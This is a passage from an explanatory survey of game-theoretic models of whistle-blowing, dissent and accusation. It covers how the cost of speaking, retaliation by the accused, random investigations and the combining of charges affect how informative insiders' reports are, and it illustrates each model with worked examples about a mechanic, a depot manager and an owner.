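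Ekmekci and Lauermann find that costs help only when the citizens and the policy-maker disagree enough about the standard of proof, or when the citizens' information is poor enough. If each citizen's information is right 60% of the time, costs help when the policy-maker's standard is above 60% or below 40%. Between those levels, citizens with unfavourable information would stay at home even if joining were free, so costs can only do harm. An engineer and a board who want the same degree of certainty before delaying a product are in this middle range, so the board would gain nothing from a penalty for speaking.

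The comparison is also between costs that vary from person to person and no costs, so it does not directly support making everyone's penalty heavier. Participation can collapse because, if fewer informed people join, the policy-maker is less likely to react, which gives the rest less reason to join. In the version where costs are spread evenly, Ekmekci and Lauermann find that a small increase in noise can end all informative participation at once.

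### Whistle-blowing that works best as a threat

*Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2014) models a lower court, a higher court that can reverse it, and a potential whistle-blower, who may be a judge on the lower court or an outsider such as an interest group. The lower court hears a case and rules. The whistle-blower has seen the facts and can publish a dissent at a cost to herself, but she cannot make a false report. The higher court sees the ruling and any dissent but has to spend time on a review to learn the facts. The lower court and the whistle-blower don't know how burdensome the higher court will find that review.

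A review exposes the truth, so nobody gains by objecting to a ruling that the higher court would uphold. The whistle-blower dissents when

(her gain from a reversal − her share of the court's embarrassment) × (the increase in the chance of a review) > the cost of dissenting

The mechanic's rule applies here too, but without the private gain. Every dissent is true, so the burden of dissenting can't make dissent more truthful, but it does affect which breaches are worth reporting. When the burden is heavy, the whistle-blower reports only rulings that are badly wrong, so the higher court expects a serious breach and is more willing to review. When the burden is light, she also reports minor breaches, which the higher court can't tell from serious ones without a review. Beim and colleagues conclude that whistle-blowing is most informative when it is rare, but the information it gives the higher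 court is about how serious the breach is.

The lower court anticipates all this. In a search-and-seizure example, the lower court wants to condemn searches that the higher court thinks reasonable, but it obeys if the risk of reversal is high enough. Beim and colleagues illustrate their model with the facts of cases spread evenly from 0 to 1. On this scale, correcting the worst possible breach is worth 0.8 to the higher court.

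| Cost of dissenting | Contested cases in which the lower court obeys | What the whistle-blower does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | Reports every breach |
| About 0.11 | 55% | Stays silent, because the lower court avoids the breaches she would report |
| About 0.25 or more | 27% | Stays silent about every breach |

If dissent costs nothing, the whistle-blower reports so many small breaches that a dissent leads to a review only 26% of the time. At a cost of 0.11, a dissent would lead to a review 36% of the time, and the lower court behaves better to avoid one. At higher costs, the threat of dissent weakens until the lower court behaves as though there were no whistle-blower. The lower court never obeys fully, whatever the cost, because there is always a chance that the higher court will be too busy to review.

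In the lower two rows of the table, the higher court hears no dissent, yet the lower court obeys twice as often in one row as in the other. To tell these two cases apart, the higher court would have to know what a judge loses by dissenting as well as how often judges dissent.

Appointing a whistle-blower who shares the higher court's views doesn't solve the problem of too many reports. By the time she decides whether to dissent, the breach has happened and seems worth correcting. She has no reason to consider how another dissent about a small matter weakens the threat in other cases. Beim and colleagues show that she reports too much even if dissenting is no burden to her and she takes full account of the burden of a review. They suggest that a judge might avoid this by building a reputation for objecting only to outrageous rulings.

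The model fits some facts about American courts. Judges on the federal courts of appeals usually dissent in fewer than 10% of cases, and the Supreme Court is more likely to take a case if there was a dissent, although it still turns many of them down. It is even more likely to take a case when the solicitor general, the government's advocate before the Court, asks it to, and these requests are much rarer than dissents. Their rarity may make them more informative, but Beim and colleagues acknowledge that the solicitor general's office also has skilled lawyers who deal with the justices repeatedly. The model also predicts that a conservative higher court should be more likely to review a liberal ruling when the dissent comes from a relatively liberal judge. Beim and colleagues propose testing this but do not do so.

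### High trust and low trust at the same cost

The examples with fixed motives also hold constant p, the mechanic's chance of getting the brakes repaired. In practice, p depends on whether the owner believes her. *Trust, Coordination, and The Industrial Organization of Political Activism* (Battaglini and Bénabou, 2003) lets the chance of success and the decision-maker's belief adjust to each other, and the cost of speaking then does much less to make people truthful.

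In one example, a single interest group knows whether a policy is warranted. The policy-maker puts the chance at 40% and will adopt the policy only if her estimate reaches 50%. The group gains 10 from an unwarranted policy and more from a warranted one, and lobbying costs 2. If the group lobbied only when the policy was warranted, the policy-maker would agree whenever it lobbied, so the group would do better to lobby every time. But if it did, she would ignore it. In equilibrium, the group always lobbies when the policy is warranted and does so two-thirds of the time when it is not. Lobbying then raises the policy-maker's estimate to exactly 50%, and she agrees one time in five, so the group's expected gain from lobbying for an unwarranted policy equals the cost of 2.

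If the cost doubles to 4, the policy-maker agrees more often, two times in five, but the group still lobbies in two-thirds of the unwarranted cases, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1.5. Battaglini and Bénabou point out that the policy-maker gains nothing from this lobbying, since it only ever makes her indifferent between agreeing and refusing, and society loses whatever the group spent.

A cost above 10 would end unwarranted lobbying, as long as a warranted policy was still worth more than that to the group. Battaglini and Bénabou set this case aside because lobbying is usually cheap compared with what it can win. They cite insurance companies that gave $129,326 to the chairman of a congressional finance committee in 1985, when tax rules worth millions to the companies were at stake. But an employee who speaks up could lose her career, and few people have that much to gain from a false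 report, so the case they set aside may describe whistle-blowers better than lobbyists.

With three groups, the same lobbying cost can lead to two very different outcomes. Suppose that each group's information is right 80% of the time, and that the policy-maker is initially 40% confident that the policy is warranted and needs to be 60% confident to adopt it. Each group gains 10 from an unwarranted policy and 20 from a warranted one, and lobbying costs 3. Under low trust, the policy-maker responds only if all three groups lobby. A group with unfavourable information knows that its lobbying will matter only if the other two back it up, so it has room to exaggerate, and it lobbies 63% of the time. Under high trust, she sometimes responds when only two groups lobby. The third group's silence then counts against the claim, so the two that lobby have to be more credible, and a group with unfavourable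 information lobbies only 9% of the time.

One group's lobbying has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 under low trust and 3 under high trust, though the groups give up just as much to lobby and are just as well informed in both cases. Distrust leads the groups to exaggerate, which justifies the distrust. Battaglini and Bénabou suggest that a similar cycle may help explain why, between 1960 and 1985, Germany lost 37 working days per thousand workers to strikes and Italy lost 1,180, but they don't test the idea against other explanations.

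They also find that trust is low when the policy-maker needs little persuading and high when she needs a lot. A decision-maker who already half agrees with her insiders may therefore hear more unfounded complaints than one who is hard to persuade.

### Protest under repression

Ruth Kricheli, Yair Livne and Beatriz Magaloni apply signalling theory to dictatorships. According to Good Authority's *Repression and Mass Protests in Non-Democratic Regimes* (2011), they argue that protests are less likely under regimes that use violence against protesters, but that such a regime is more likely to fall once a protest occurs. This resembles the depot with casual complainers, where a heavier penalty leaves fewer speakers and gives each more weight. If only people with intense grievances will risk being shot, a large protest gives the dictator alarming evidence of how widespread those grievances are.

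However, the fall of a regime is only an indirect measure of what a protest revealed. People may wait to protest until they think a violent regime is already weak, in which case its weakness leads to both the protest and the collapse. Repression also makes organising harder, so the protests that do take place may be unusually large or well organised. Either explanation would make protests rarer and more often followed by the regime's fall, even if nobody learned anything new from them.

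### Who pays and how to read silence

All these models assume that the cost of speaking doesn't depend on whether the report is true, and the argument that cost makes dissent more believable relies heavily on this assumption. In the first depot, motives run up to 10 with a fault and up to 4 without one. If everyone who speaks faces a cost of 2, the likelihood ratio of dissent is 1.6. If the cost is 5 for people who report real faults but still 2 for people who report imaginary ones, half of the insiders speak in either case and the ratio is 1, as it was in regime C, where the penalty fell mainly on true reports.

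Some insiders may also lose more than others by speaking, for reasons unconnected with the fault. A mechanic with another job waiting for her might lose 1, while a colleague with a mortgage and no other offers loses 3. With the same spread of motives, the mechanic's letter has a ratio of only 1.2 and the colleague's has a ratio of 2.8. The owner should therefore give more weight to the colleague's letter, but only if she knows about the mortgage. Outsiders often find it hard to tell what somebody gave up by speaking, and some people exaggerate it.

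A policy-maker needs even more background knowledge to interpret silence. In Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995), the policy-maker learns from who stays at home as well as from who acts. In the equilibria Battaglini and Bénabou study, a group with favourable information always lobbies, so only groups with unfavourable information are ever silent. In the example with three groups, one group's silence has a ratio of 0.25 under both high and low trust. If fear kept half of the groups with favourable information at home and nothing else in the high-trust example changed, the ratio would be 0.70. A policy-maker who didn't know about the fear would take the silence of frightened groups as a sign that their information was unfavourable.

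The same mistake could be dangerous at the depot. Suppose that ten mechanics in a hundred always complain, the other 90 report only real faults, and the chance of a fault is 10%. When a mechanic stays silent, that chance falls to 2.2% if the penalty for speaking is 1, but only to 8.2% if it is 4. An owner who wrongly believes that her staff can speak almost freely will put the risk in a month without complaints at about a quarter of its true size.

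## Models in which the accused does the punishing

A depot manager who skips brake checks has more to fear from a mechanic's true accusation than from a mistaken one, and he can warn her against making it. Models that fix the penalty for speaking leave this out. Chassang and Padró i Miquel let the accused choose the penalty, and they conclude that a principal who responds too readily to accusations will stop receiving them. The journal version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), keeps this result from their working paper.

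### A threat that costs nothing to make

The owner first announces how often she will investigate a manager whom the mechanic has accused, and how often she will investigate one whom nobody has accused. The manager then decides whether to skip the checks, and tells the mechanic what he will do to her if the owner investigates. The mechanic knows whether the manager skipped the checks, and tells the owner that he is either guilty or innocent. The owner investigates with the probability she announced, and the manager keeps his word. He never sees the mechanic's message, only whether the owner investigates.

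Suppose the owner investigates every accusation and nothing else. The manager then knows that the mechanic has talked if an investigator arrives, and he can threaten to ruin her if that happens. She keeps quiet, so no investigator comes and he never has to carry out the threat. It therefore doesn't matter how much trouble ruining her would have caused him. A bribe would be more expensive, because he would have to pay it whenever she kept quiet.

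The owner can make the threat more burdensome for the manager by sometimes investigating managers whom nobody has accused. The mechanic then has *plausible deniability*, because an investigation could have happened without a report from her. But she also risks punishment even if she keeps quiet, so she has less to gain from silence and the manager has to threaten something worse. He also has to carry out the threat whenever a random investigation reaches his depot, even though she kept quiet.

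The manager's difficulty depends on the *responsiveness ratio*, λ:

λ = chance of an investigation after an accusation ÷ chance of one without an accusation

If λ is very high, the accused can be almost certain after an investigation that the mechanic reported him. If λ is 1, he learns nothing from an investigation about what she wrote, but the owner is also ignoring her letters. Raising λ lets the owner act more on the mechanic's information but makes that information harder to get.

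### The policy that deters at least cost

Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate this with example payoffs. The manager gains 5 from misconduct. He loses 10 from an investigation if he is guilty and nothing if he is innocent. If he is guilty, the mechanic gains 4 from an investigation when she has reported him and 1 when she hasn't. If he is innocent, she loses 2 from an investigation, so she doesn't want to accuse him falsely. Retaliation that lowers her payoff by r lowers his by 20r.

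The smallest threat that will keep her quiet about misconduct is

r = (4λ − 1) ÷ (λ − 1)

This is 7 when λ is 2 and 4.33 when λ is 10, and it never falls to 4. If the manager lets her report, his expected loss is 10 multiplied by the chance of an investigation after an accusation. If he silences her, it is 10 + 20r multiplied by the chance of an investigation without an accusation. He therefore expects to lose less by silencing her when 10λ > 10 + 20r. Substituting for r gives λ² − 10λ + 3 > 0, which holds when λ is above about 9.7.

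The table applies these formulas to five policies. Honest conduct is worth 0 to the manager under all of them, and the model assumes that he behaves honestly if misconduct is worth 0 or less.

| Accused managers investigated | Others investigated | λ | Misconduct is worth, if he silences her | Misconduct is worth, if he lets her report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | infinite | 5 | −5 | Misconduct, no report |
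| 100% | 2% | 50 | 3.2 | −5 | Misconduct, no report |
| 50% | 4% | 12.5 | 1.2 | 0 | Misconduct, no report |
| 20% | 5% | 4 | −0.5 | 3 | Misconduct, reported |
| 50% | 5.2% | 9.7 | 0 | 0 | Honest conduct, no report |

The policy in the last row is the best because it prevents misconduct with the fewest investigations of innocent managers. Chassang and Padró i Miquel supply the payoffs and general formulas from which the 50% and the 5.2% are calculated. Without a mechanic, the owner would have to investigate half of all managers to deter misconduct. With a mechanic whom nobody could threaten, she would never have to investigate anyone, because the prospect of a report would be enough. The manager's power to retaliate therefore makes the mechanic less useful, but having one still spares the owner about nine investigations in ten.

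A government that ignored half of all accusations might seem to be protecting the corrupt, so the paper also considers policies that follow up every accusation. With these payoffs, the owner would have to investigate only slightly more of the other managers, 5.4% instead of 5.2%. However, λ would then be nearly 19, so any manager who misbehaved anyway, perhaps because he gained more than 5 from it, would find it worthwhile to silence his mechanic.

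The owner receives no accusations in the first row of the table, where every manager misbehaves, or in the last, where none does. A similar puzzle arises in Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec's model of judges deciding whether to dissent, but there the higher court needs to know what a judge would lose by dissenting. Here the owner can learn a good deal from her own rules. If she investigates only after accusations, she should expect a guilty manager's mechanic to stay silent.

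A change in British accounting supervision may show the effect in practice. The Financial Reporting Review Panel, which policed the accounts of public companies, used to investigate only after a credible complaint. The person best placed to complain was often the company's own auditor, and the company would have had little doubt about who had complained. Between 2004 and 2005 the panel began to examine 180 to 270 companies a year, whether or not anyone had complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel report that complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011.

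They call this an anecdote, since accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time. Random checks might also encourage complaints by making it more likely that somebody will listen to the whistle-blower. Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, asks whether audits encourage whistle-blowing and lists both this effect and deniability as possible reasons.

### What complaint counts can show

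Suppose the owner has many depots, and one mechanic in five accuses their manager. The managers may all be innocent and a fifth of the mechanics malicious, or the managers may all be guilty and four-fifths of the mechanics too frightened to say so. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that if the principal knows nothing about the payoffs of the people involved, a complaint rate observed under only one policy is consistent with any level of wrongdoing, from none to universal.

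She can learn more by trying two policies in comparable groups of depots. The safest comparison raises both investigation rates by the same factor, which keeps λ the same. If both rates double, a manager expects to lose twice as much whether he silences the mechanic or lets her write. Unless he changes his conduct, he has no reason to change his threat, and the mechanic has no reason to change her message. Complaints can therefore change only where conduct has changed, and conduct can change only for the better, because the expected penalties have doubled while the gain from misconduct is the same.

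The difference in wrongdoing is therefore at least as large as the difference between the two complaint rates. Suppose 30% of mechanics complain under the lighter policy and 12% under the heavier one. Then at least 18% of managers are guilty under the lighter policy, at least 18% are honest under the heavier one, and wrongdoing is at least 18 percentage points lower under the heavier one. The same conclusions follow if complaints instead rise from 12% under the lighter policy to 30% under the heavier one. Complaints can rise as wrongdoing falls because a manager who has stopped misbehaving has less to hide, and may no longer think it worth the trouble to silence a mechanic who wants to accuse him falsely.

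The practical advice is to investigate enough managers at random to get insiders to complain, then investigate more of both accused and unaccused managers, keeping the ratio of the two rates, λ, constant, until complaints fall to an acceptable level. In the worked example, the owner starts by investigating 20% of accused managers and 5% of the rest, and managers misbehave and mechanics report them. Nothing changes at 40% and 10%. At 60% and 15%, the complaints stop because the misconduct has stopped. The owner doesn't need to know anybody's payoffs to follow this advice, but she has to carry out more investigations. With λ at 4, she needs to investigate at least 12.5% of unaccused managers, more than twice the 5.2% that would be enough if she had full information.

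These conclusions assume that managers have had time to adjust. Immediately after a change of policy, mechanics may respond while managers' conduct and threats are still what they were. Raising both rates in proportion then has no effect on complaints, so a lack of movement may only mean that it is too soon to tell. Two other changes are more useful in this period:

- The owner can raise only the rate for managers whom nobody has accused. This gives frightened mechanics more cover. If none of them is malicious, the increase in complaints is a minimum for the amount of wrongdoing that they had been hiding.
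- She can raise only the rate for accused managers. This gives mechanics no extra cover, so if managers can't find out what they wrote, new complaints can come only from people who want an innocent manager investigated. The increase is a minimum for the number of malicious reporters.

### When deniability protects the wrong person

Random investigations can conceal a false accuser as easily as an honest one. In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's variations, the mechanic gains 2 when the owner investigates an innocent manager, whatever she has written. When the owner investigates a guilty manager, the mechanic gains 3.5 if she has accused him and 1 if she hasn't. An innocent manager now loses 2 when investigated, and a guilty one loses 10. Retaliating reduces the manager's payoff by as much as before.

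Both kinds of manager would like to silence this mechanic, but the guilty one has more to lose and will give up more to do it. By the paper's formulas, a guilty manager silences her when λ is above about 8.7, and an innocent one only when it is above 21. Suppose that managers gain different amounts from misconduct, so that some are guilty and some aren't. She then accuses all of them when λ is below 8.7 and none of them when it is above 21. In between, she accuses only innocent managers, because the guilty ones have frightened her into silence. The owner can't get a useful letter from her at any λ, although an owner who also employs honest mechanics may still learn from the total.

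Random investigations can also harm honest managers enough to cause misconduct. In another variation, an investigation lowers an innocent manager's payoff by 4.5 and a guilty one's by 10, and the mechanic again has the payoffs of the main example. Suppose the owner investigates 60% of accused managers and 10% of those not accused. Misconduct, which the mechanic would report, is worth 5 − 6 = −1 to the manager, while honesty lowers his expected payoff by only 0.45, so he behaves. Raising the rate for managers who are not accused to 30% gives the mechanic more protection, but honesty then lowers the manager's expected payoff by 1.35, so he does better to misbehave and let the mechanic report it to the owner.

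Some insiders would stay silent even if nobody threatened them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention Jean Ensminger's research on a World Bank programme in the arid lands of Kenya, where villagers apparently didn't report flagrant corruption for fear of losing later projects. An investigation of the guilty would have hurt the villagers too. Random checks don't solve this problem, although a promise to continue the funding might.

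A different problem arises if somebody in head office lets the manager see the file once an investigation begins. He can then limit his threat to cases where the file names the mechanic. He again loses nothing by making the threat, because he will never have to carry it out after a random investigation. The general version of the model allows for partial leaks, and the minimum estimates of wrongdoing from policies with the same λ still hold. But a low λ gives the mechanic real protection only if the investigation doesn't reveal what she said.

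The owner must also keep her promise to investigate at random. Under the best policy in the worked example, all the managers behave, so she knows that every manager she investigates is innocent. Cancelling these investigations would save money this month, but once managers expect her to cancel them, they can silence their mechanics at no cost.

One way to bind the owner is to garble the reports before she sees them, as in Stanley Warner's randomised surveys of the 1960s. The mechanic privately chooses between two lotteries. If she wants to accuse the manager, she picks the one that records "investigate" half the time, and otherwise the one that records it 5% of the time. The owner investigates whenever the record tells her to, and neither she nor the manager can tell from one record which lottery the mechanic chose. The owner can still work out how many mechanics made an accusation:

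share who accused = (share of records marked "investigate" − 0.05) ÷ (0.50 − 0.05)

If 14% of the records are marked, 20% of the mechanics accused their managers. In Warner's own method, respondents are told to randomise their answers themselves, and a frightened one could ignore the instruction and always give the safe answer. Here the lottery randomises each answer after the mechanic gives it, so even a mechanic who says the manager is innocent may set off an investigation. Researchers have since tested garbled surveys in the field.

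### Two witnesses to two different offences

The main conclusion is the same when several mechanics have all seen the same misconduct. If the owner never investigates without an accusation, a manager who gains from misconduct can silence them all. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) studies insiders who have each seen something different. A manager has two opportunities to commit an offence, each in front of a different insider, and gains a little from each offence he commits. The principal, who may be a court or an employer deciding whether to dismiss him, has no evidence except whether each insider accuses him.

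An accuser may suffer retaliation or social stigma, and she suffers more if the manager escapes punishment. This is plausible because a manager who has lost his job has less power over his former staff. An insider is therefore more willing to accuse him if she expects somebody else to do the same. Insiders also have private feelings about the manager, which lead some to want him punished even if he is innocent and others to want him protected even if he is guilty.

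The principal has to decide how to combine two accusations. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the manager committed each offence, independently of the other, and she wants to be 90% sure before punishing him. If she judges each accusation separately, she must let him off. But there is a 96% chance that he committed at least one offence, so if she judges the accusations together, she should punish him. Criminal courts usually judge accusations separately. Firms routinely combine them when deciding whether to dismiss somebody, and some legal scholars have recommended that courts do so too.

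When charges are judged together and the punishment for a convicted manager is very severe compared with what he gains from an offence, the only stable outcome is one in which the principal needs both insiders' accusations to convict him, and even then convicts only some of the time. If one accusation were enough, two would make his guilt more likely than conviction requires, and the principal would convict him for certain whenever both insiders accused him. With so much to lose, he would never offend. But then the principal would have no reason to believe the accusations and would never convict, so he could offend safely.

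The manager adapts by committing at most one offence, because one genuine victim will probably accuse him alone, while two might well both come forward. This limit creates the *negative correlation* in the model, meaning that an insider who has seen an offence can infer that the other insider has seen nothing.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the manager commits one offence half the time and none the other half, and is equally likely to take either of his two opportunities. Each insider accuses him 30% of the time if she has seen an offence and 10% of the time if she hasn't. An insider who has seen an offence knows that the other hasn't, so she expects the other to accuse him only 10% of the time. An insider who has seen nothing thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other has seen an offence, so she expects the other to accuse him about 17% of the time, which makes a false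 accuser less likely than a truthful one to face the manager alone.

That discourages true accusations and encourages false ones, which brings the two reporting rates closer together. Agreement between the insiders is also poor evidence. The two accusations together are only 3 times as likely when the manager has committed an offence as when he hasn't, because at least one of the accusers must have seen nothing. With the same reporting rates, two independent witnesses to the *same* offence would give a likelihood ratio of 9.

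Pei and Strulovici prove that as the punishment becomes very large relative to the gain from an offence, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. A harsher punishment means convictions must be rarer, since otherwise the manager would never offend and the argument above would apply again. An insider therefore worries more about accusing him and failing, and the difference in how likely she thinks others are to accuse him too matters more to her than what she has seen.

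Accusations that carry almost no information can't do much to raise the principal's belief that the manager is guilty. She convicts only when that belief reaches her standard of proof, so the manager must already be offending nearly that often. If she convicts at 10% certainty, he offends slightly less than 10% of the time, and 90% of the people she convicts are innocent. If she requires 90% certainty, only 10% of them are innocent, but he offends almost 90% of the time. Changing the standard can't reduce both the offense rate and the share of convicted people who are innocent.

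### Judging each accusation separately

If the principal instead convicts only when she is sure enough that the manager committed a particular offence, a second insider's accusation about a different offence no longer makes the first accusation more credible. In equilibrium, two accusations make conviction exactly twice as likely as one, so a second offence adds the same risk for the manager whether or not he has committed the first. He therefore decides on each offence independently, and an insider who has seen one learns nothing about whether the other insider has too. True and false accusers see the same chance that the other insider will also accuse the manager, so this expectation no longer discourages true accusations more than false ones.

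The likelihood ratio of an accusation then approaches a number that Pei and Strulovici call R. Measure each insider's reluctance to see the manager convicted on a scale where having witnessed an offence is worth 1. An insider whose reluctance is below 0 would like to see him convicted even if he were innocent. If Φ(x) is the share of insiders whose reluctance is below x, then

R = area under Φ up to 1 ÷ area under Φ up to 0

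If reluctance follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of insiders would like an innocent manager convicted, and R is about 4.8. If the standard deviation is 2, about 31% would, and R is about 2. Even severe punishment doesn't raise the ratio above R. Convictions become so rare that almost the only insiders who accuse the manager are those who lose almost nothing by doing so, and that loss is too small to distinguish sincere accusers from spiteful ones.

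A drawback of separate judgment is that some managers now commit both offences. The table compares the two rules when the punishment is very severe, holding constant the share of convicted managers who are innocent. The figures, calculated from the paper's formulas, are the expected number of offences out of a possible two.

| Convicted managers who are innocent | Charges judged together | Judged separately, R = 4.8 | Judged separately, R = 2 |
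|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Separate judgment prevents more offences when few insiders are inclined to lie and the principal can tolerate more wrongful convictions. If her limit on wrongful convictions is 10%, R must exceed 5.5 for separate judgment to be the better rule, but if her limit is 50%, R need only exceed 1.5. An employer with reliable staff might therefore do better to judge each complaint on its own merits, although one who is very afraid of dismissing an innocent person might not.

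This recommendation is more qualified than the one in an earlier version of the paper. Pei and Strulovici (2020) found that with severe punishment and separate charges, accusations became almost perfectly informative and offences almost disappeared. In the 2021 model, the ratio stops at R, and either rule can be better.

### Lighter punishment and other remedies

If an employer cannot judge charges separately, or thinks it absurd to keep somebody who is almost certainly guilty of something, it can lower the penalty instead. This idea was already in the first version of the work, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019). The 2020 version explains that with a moderate penalty, the employer can sometimes convict on a single accusation. A manager who has committed one offence then adds less to his risk by committing another. Insiders who have seen an offence can therefore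 expect others to have seen one too, which makes them more willing to report it and makes their reports more believable. Fewer managers offend, but those who do may commit more offences. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is for one manager to commit two offences than for two managers to commit one each.

More witnesses don't help if the principal still judges charges together under a severe penalty. In the 2020 version, Pei and Strulovici find that with more potential accusers, each accuses more often, but their combined reports contain less information and the manager offends more. Free-riding, where each insider leaves complaining to somebody else, therefore doesn't explain the failure. Concern for the other insider also makes matters worse, because someone who has seen an offence infers that the other person was probably spared, which weakens her wish to have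 the manager punished.

Letting insiders talk to each other first would reduce the risk that one of them accuses the accused alone, but it would also make their agreement less informative. Having them report one after another doesn't remove the problem, because nobody wants to be first and later accusers may not know how many more reports the principal needs. Frances Xu Lee and Wing Suen model the timing of such accusations and offer an explanation of why real victims sometimes wait. Ing-Haw Cheng and Alice Hsiaw also study insiders who don't want to report alone, but the insiders in their model have independent information about the accused, so the negative correlation doesn't arise.

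That correlation depends on the offender weighing the risk of punishment and limiting his offences. In practice, somebody who has harassed one colleague may be more likely to have harassed another. The 2020 version partly addresses this objection by adding managers who never want to offend. Seeing an offence then shows that the manager isn't one of these, but under a severe penalty it still makes a second offence less likely. The model doesn't include managers who offend compulsively whatever the penalty. Victims of such a manager could expect him to have other victims, so the argument for disbelieving them would fail.

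Pei and Strulovici don't test the mechanism directly in the paper. They cite American federal figures in which only 16% of the harassment charges filed in 2017 ended in the accuser's favour. That makes the fear of a failed accusation realistic, but it doesn't show that true accusers expect fewer people to join them than false accusers do. They also warn that their results apply to people who correctly anticipate one another's behaviour, and that learning to do so may take time after a sudden change in the rules. They suggest that many abusers before the MeToo movement underestimated the consequences of exposure. Pei (2026) lists a paper with Strulovici on the same question, *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?*, as under revision for the *RAND Journal of Economics*.

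## Models in which the organisation sets the penalty for dissent

A guilty manager has an obvious reason to silence his mechanic, but an owner who wants to know about dangerous brakes may also adopt rules that discourage people from telling her. In several models, such rules arise because organisations need staff both to work hard and to speak frankly, and the pay and penalties that encourage hard work can discourage frankness.

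### Pay that rewards agreement

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies firms in which a supervisor has to judge a worker's performance subjectively. The blog post *Why Yes Men* outlines the set-up. A boss wants to estimate some quantity and asks a worker to investigate it. The harder the worker tries, the more accurate her estimate. The boss also has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true answer, he can judge her work only by how close her estimate comes to his.

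Suppose the depot manager wants to know how many weeks a type of brake pad lasts. His rough estimate is 12, and he pays the mechanic more the closer her answer is to it. This gives her a reason to measure carefully, because a careful measurement will be near the truth and his estimate probably is too. But suppose she measures 8 weeks and then hears that he expects 12. If she is sure the rumour is true, she earns most by answering 12, and he learns nothing from her answer. If she thinks the rumour and her own measurement are equally good guides to his estimate, she does best to answer 10. He could correct for this if he knew what she had heard, but he usually doesn't.

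In this example, the mechanic loses money for disagreeing only because the manager has no better way to reward effort, not because anyone wants to punish dissent. Her loss grows with the size of the disagreement, so the pay scheme most discourages the reports that would change his mind most. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether, accepting less effort in return for honesty. He also finds that the desire to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised.

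The argument depends on the firm never finding out how long the pads last. If the firm records this, it can pay the mechanic for accuracy, and she no longer has a reason to guess what the manager thinks.

### The price of an early warning

Many projects eventually show whether somebody did good work, unless the owner stops them first. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model a principal who employs an agent to run a project. The principal can't see how hard the agent chooses to work. The agent then privately learns how likely the project is to succeed and reports this to her. The insider here is the agent, so his bad news may reflect on his own work.

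The principal doesn't have to pay extra for the warning if she uses it in a way that doesn't affect the project's result. For example, she might license another company's technology in case her own team fails. The project still runs to its end, and its result gives her evidence of how hard the agent worked. She can pay him according to that result alone, so he loses nothing by telling her the truth.

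Cancelling the project is different, because nobody then finds out whether it would have failed. An agent who expects to earn nothing from either a cancelled project or a failed one will keep quiet and hope the project succeeds. To get a warning, the principal has to pay the agent more for reporting bad news than for failing without warning. But an idle agent has bad news to report more often, so this payment also rewards idleness. The principal then has to offer more for success to make hard work worthwhile again.

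An invented example shows what this costs her. A success earns the owner 40 and a failure loses her 30. Halfway through, the project manager learns whether the project's prospects are good (an 80% chance of success), doubtful (40%) or poor (20%). If he has worked hard, 80% of projects are good, 10% doubtful and 10% poor. If he hasn't, 20% are good, 40% doubtful and 40% poor. Working hard is as bad for him as losing 3.6 in pay. The table gives the lowest pay that makes him work hard and report honestly. He gets nothing for a failure under any of the policies.

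| Projects the owner cancels | Pay for success | Pay after cancellation | Owner's expected gain after pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | 10.6 |
| Poor ones | 12 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Poor and doubtful ones | 15 | 6 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the manager of a doubtful project has a 40% chance of earning 15 if he says nothing, so the owner must pay him 6 to admit that the project is doubtful. A doubtful project loses her 2 on average, and one project in ten is doubtful, so cancelling them saves her 0.2 per project but adds 2.4 to the manager's expected pay. She therefore does better to let doubtful projects continue.

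Levitt and Snyder prove in general that a principal who wants hard work should cancel some projects but let others continue at an expected loss. They also find that the agent's pay after a cancellation should fall between his pay for success and for failure. They compare this arrangement to honour codes that punish people less if they come forward, and to lighter sentences for defendants who plead guilty.

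The owner may not be able to keep a promise to leave doubtful projects alone. Once the manager has told her honestly that a project will probably lose money, she will want to stop it. If he expects this, her only remaining options are the first and last rows of the table, and she does better with the first, in which she gets no warnings. Levitt and Snyder show that an owner who cannot commit herself may stop seeking warnings for this reason, particularly when hard work makes a large difference to the chance of success.

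One remedy is to let the manager decide whether to cancel the project, with the same pay as before. Another is to have an owner who is too busy to interfere much. Levitt and Snyder also mention moving a project team to another site and giving it more control over its spending. They offer these as anecdotes because they had no systematic data to test the model.

The conflict between effort and candour is weaker when the insider isn't responsible for the bad news. Levitt and Snyder give independent auditors as an example, although an auditor who later discovers that he missed a fraud has his own mistake to hide. A mechanic who reports that her manager skipped the brake checks isn't responsible for the lapse, so the owner can reward her for the report without rewarding her for bad work.

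### When protecting whistle-blowers reduces effort

*Whistleblowing* (Ting, 2008) adds a manager between the insider, who is an employee, and the principal, who is a politician outside the agency. The employee's effort determines the quality of a project, and the manager decides whether to approve the project and whether to discipline the employee. The employee and the politician both want only good projects to go ahead. If the employee blows the whistle, the politician learns the project's quality and can overrule the manager.

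Whether the politician should protect the whistle-blower depends on the manager's preferences. Ting finds that if the manager leans towards approving projects, the effort lost through protection may outweigh the information gained for the politician, and the best policy may be to ban whistle-blowing. If the manager leans towards rejecting projects, protection stops him from suppressing effort, and the politician always benefits.

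In an example with invented figures, a city bus agency is deciding whether to install a new braking system. The mayor gains 10 from safe new brakes, loses 20 from unsafe ones, and gets 0 from keeping the old ones. The new brakes have a 90% chance of being safe if the agency's engineer works hard and a 50% chance if she doesn't. Working hard lowers the engineer's payoff by 3, and her wish to see safe brakes on the buses isn't enough to make her do it. Losing her job would lower her payoff by 10.

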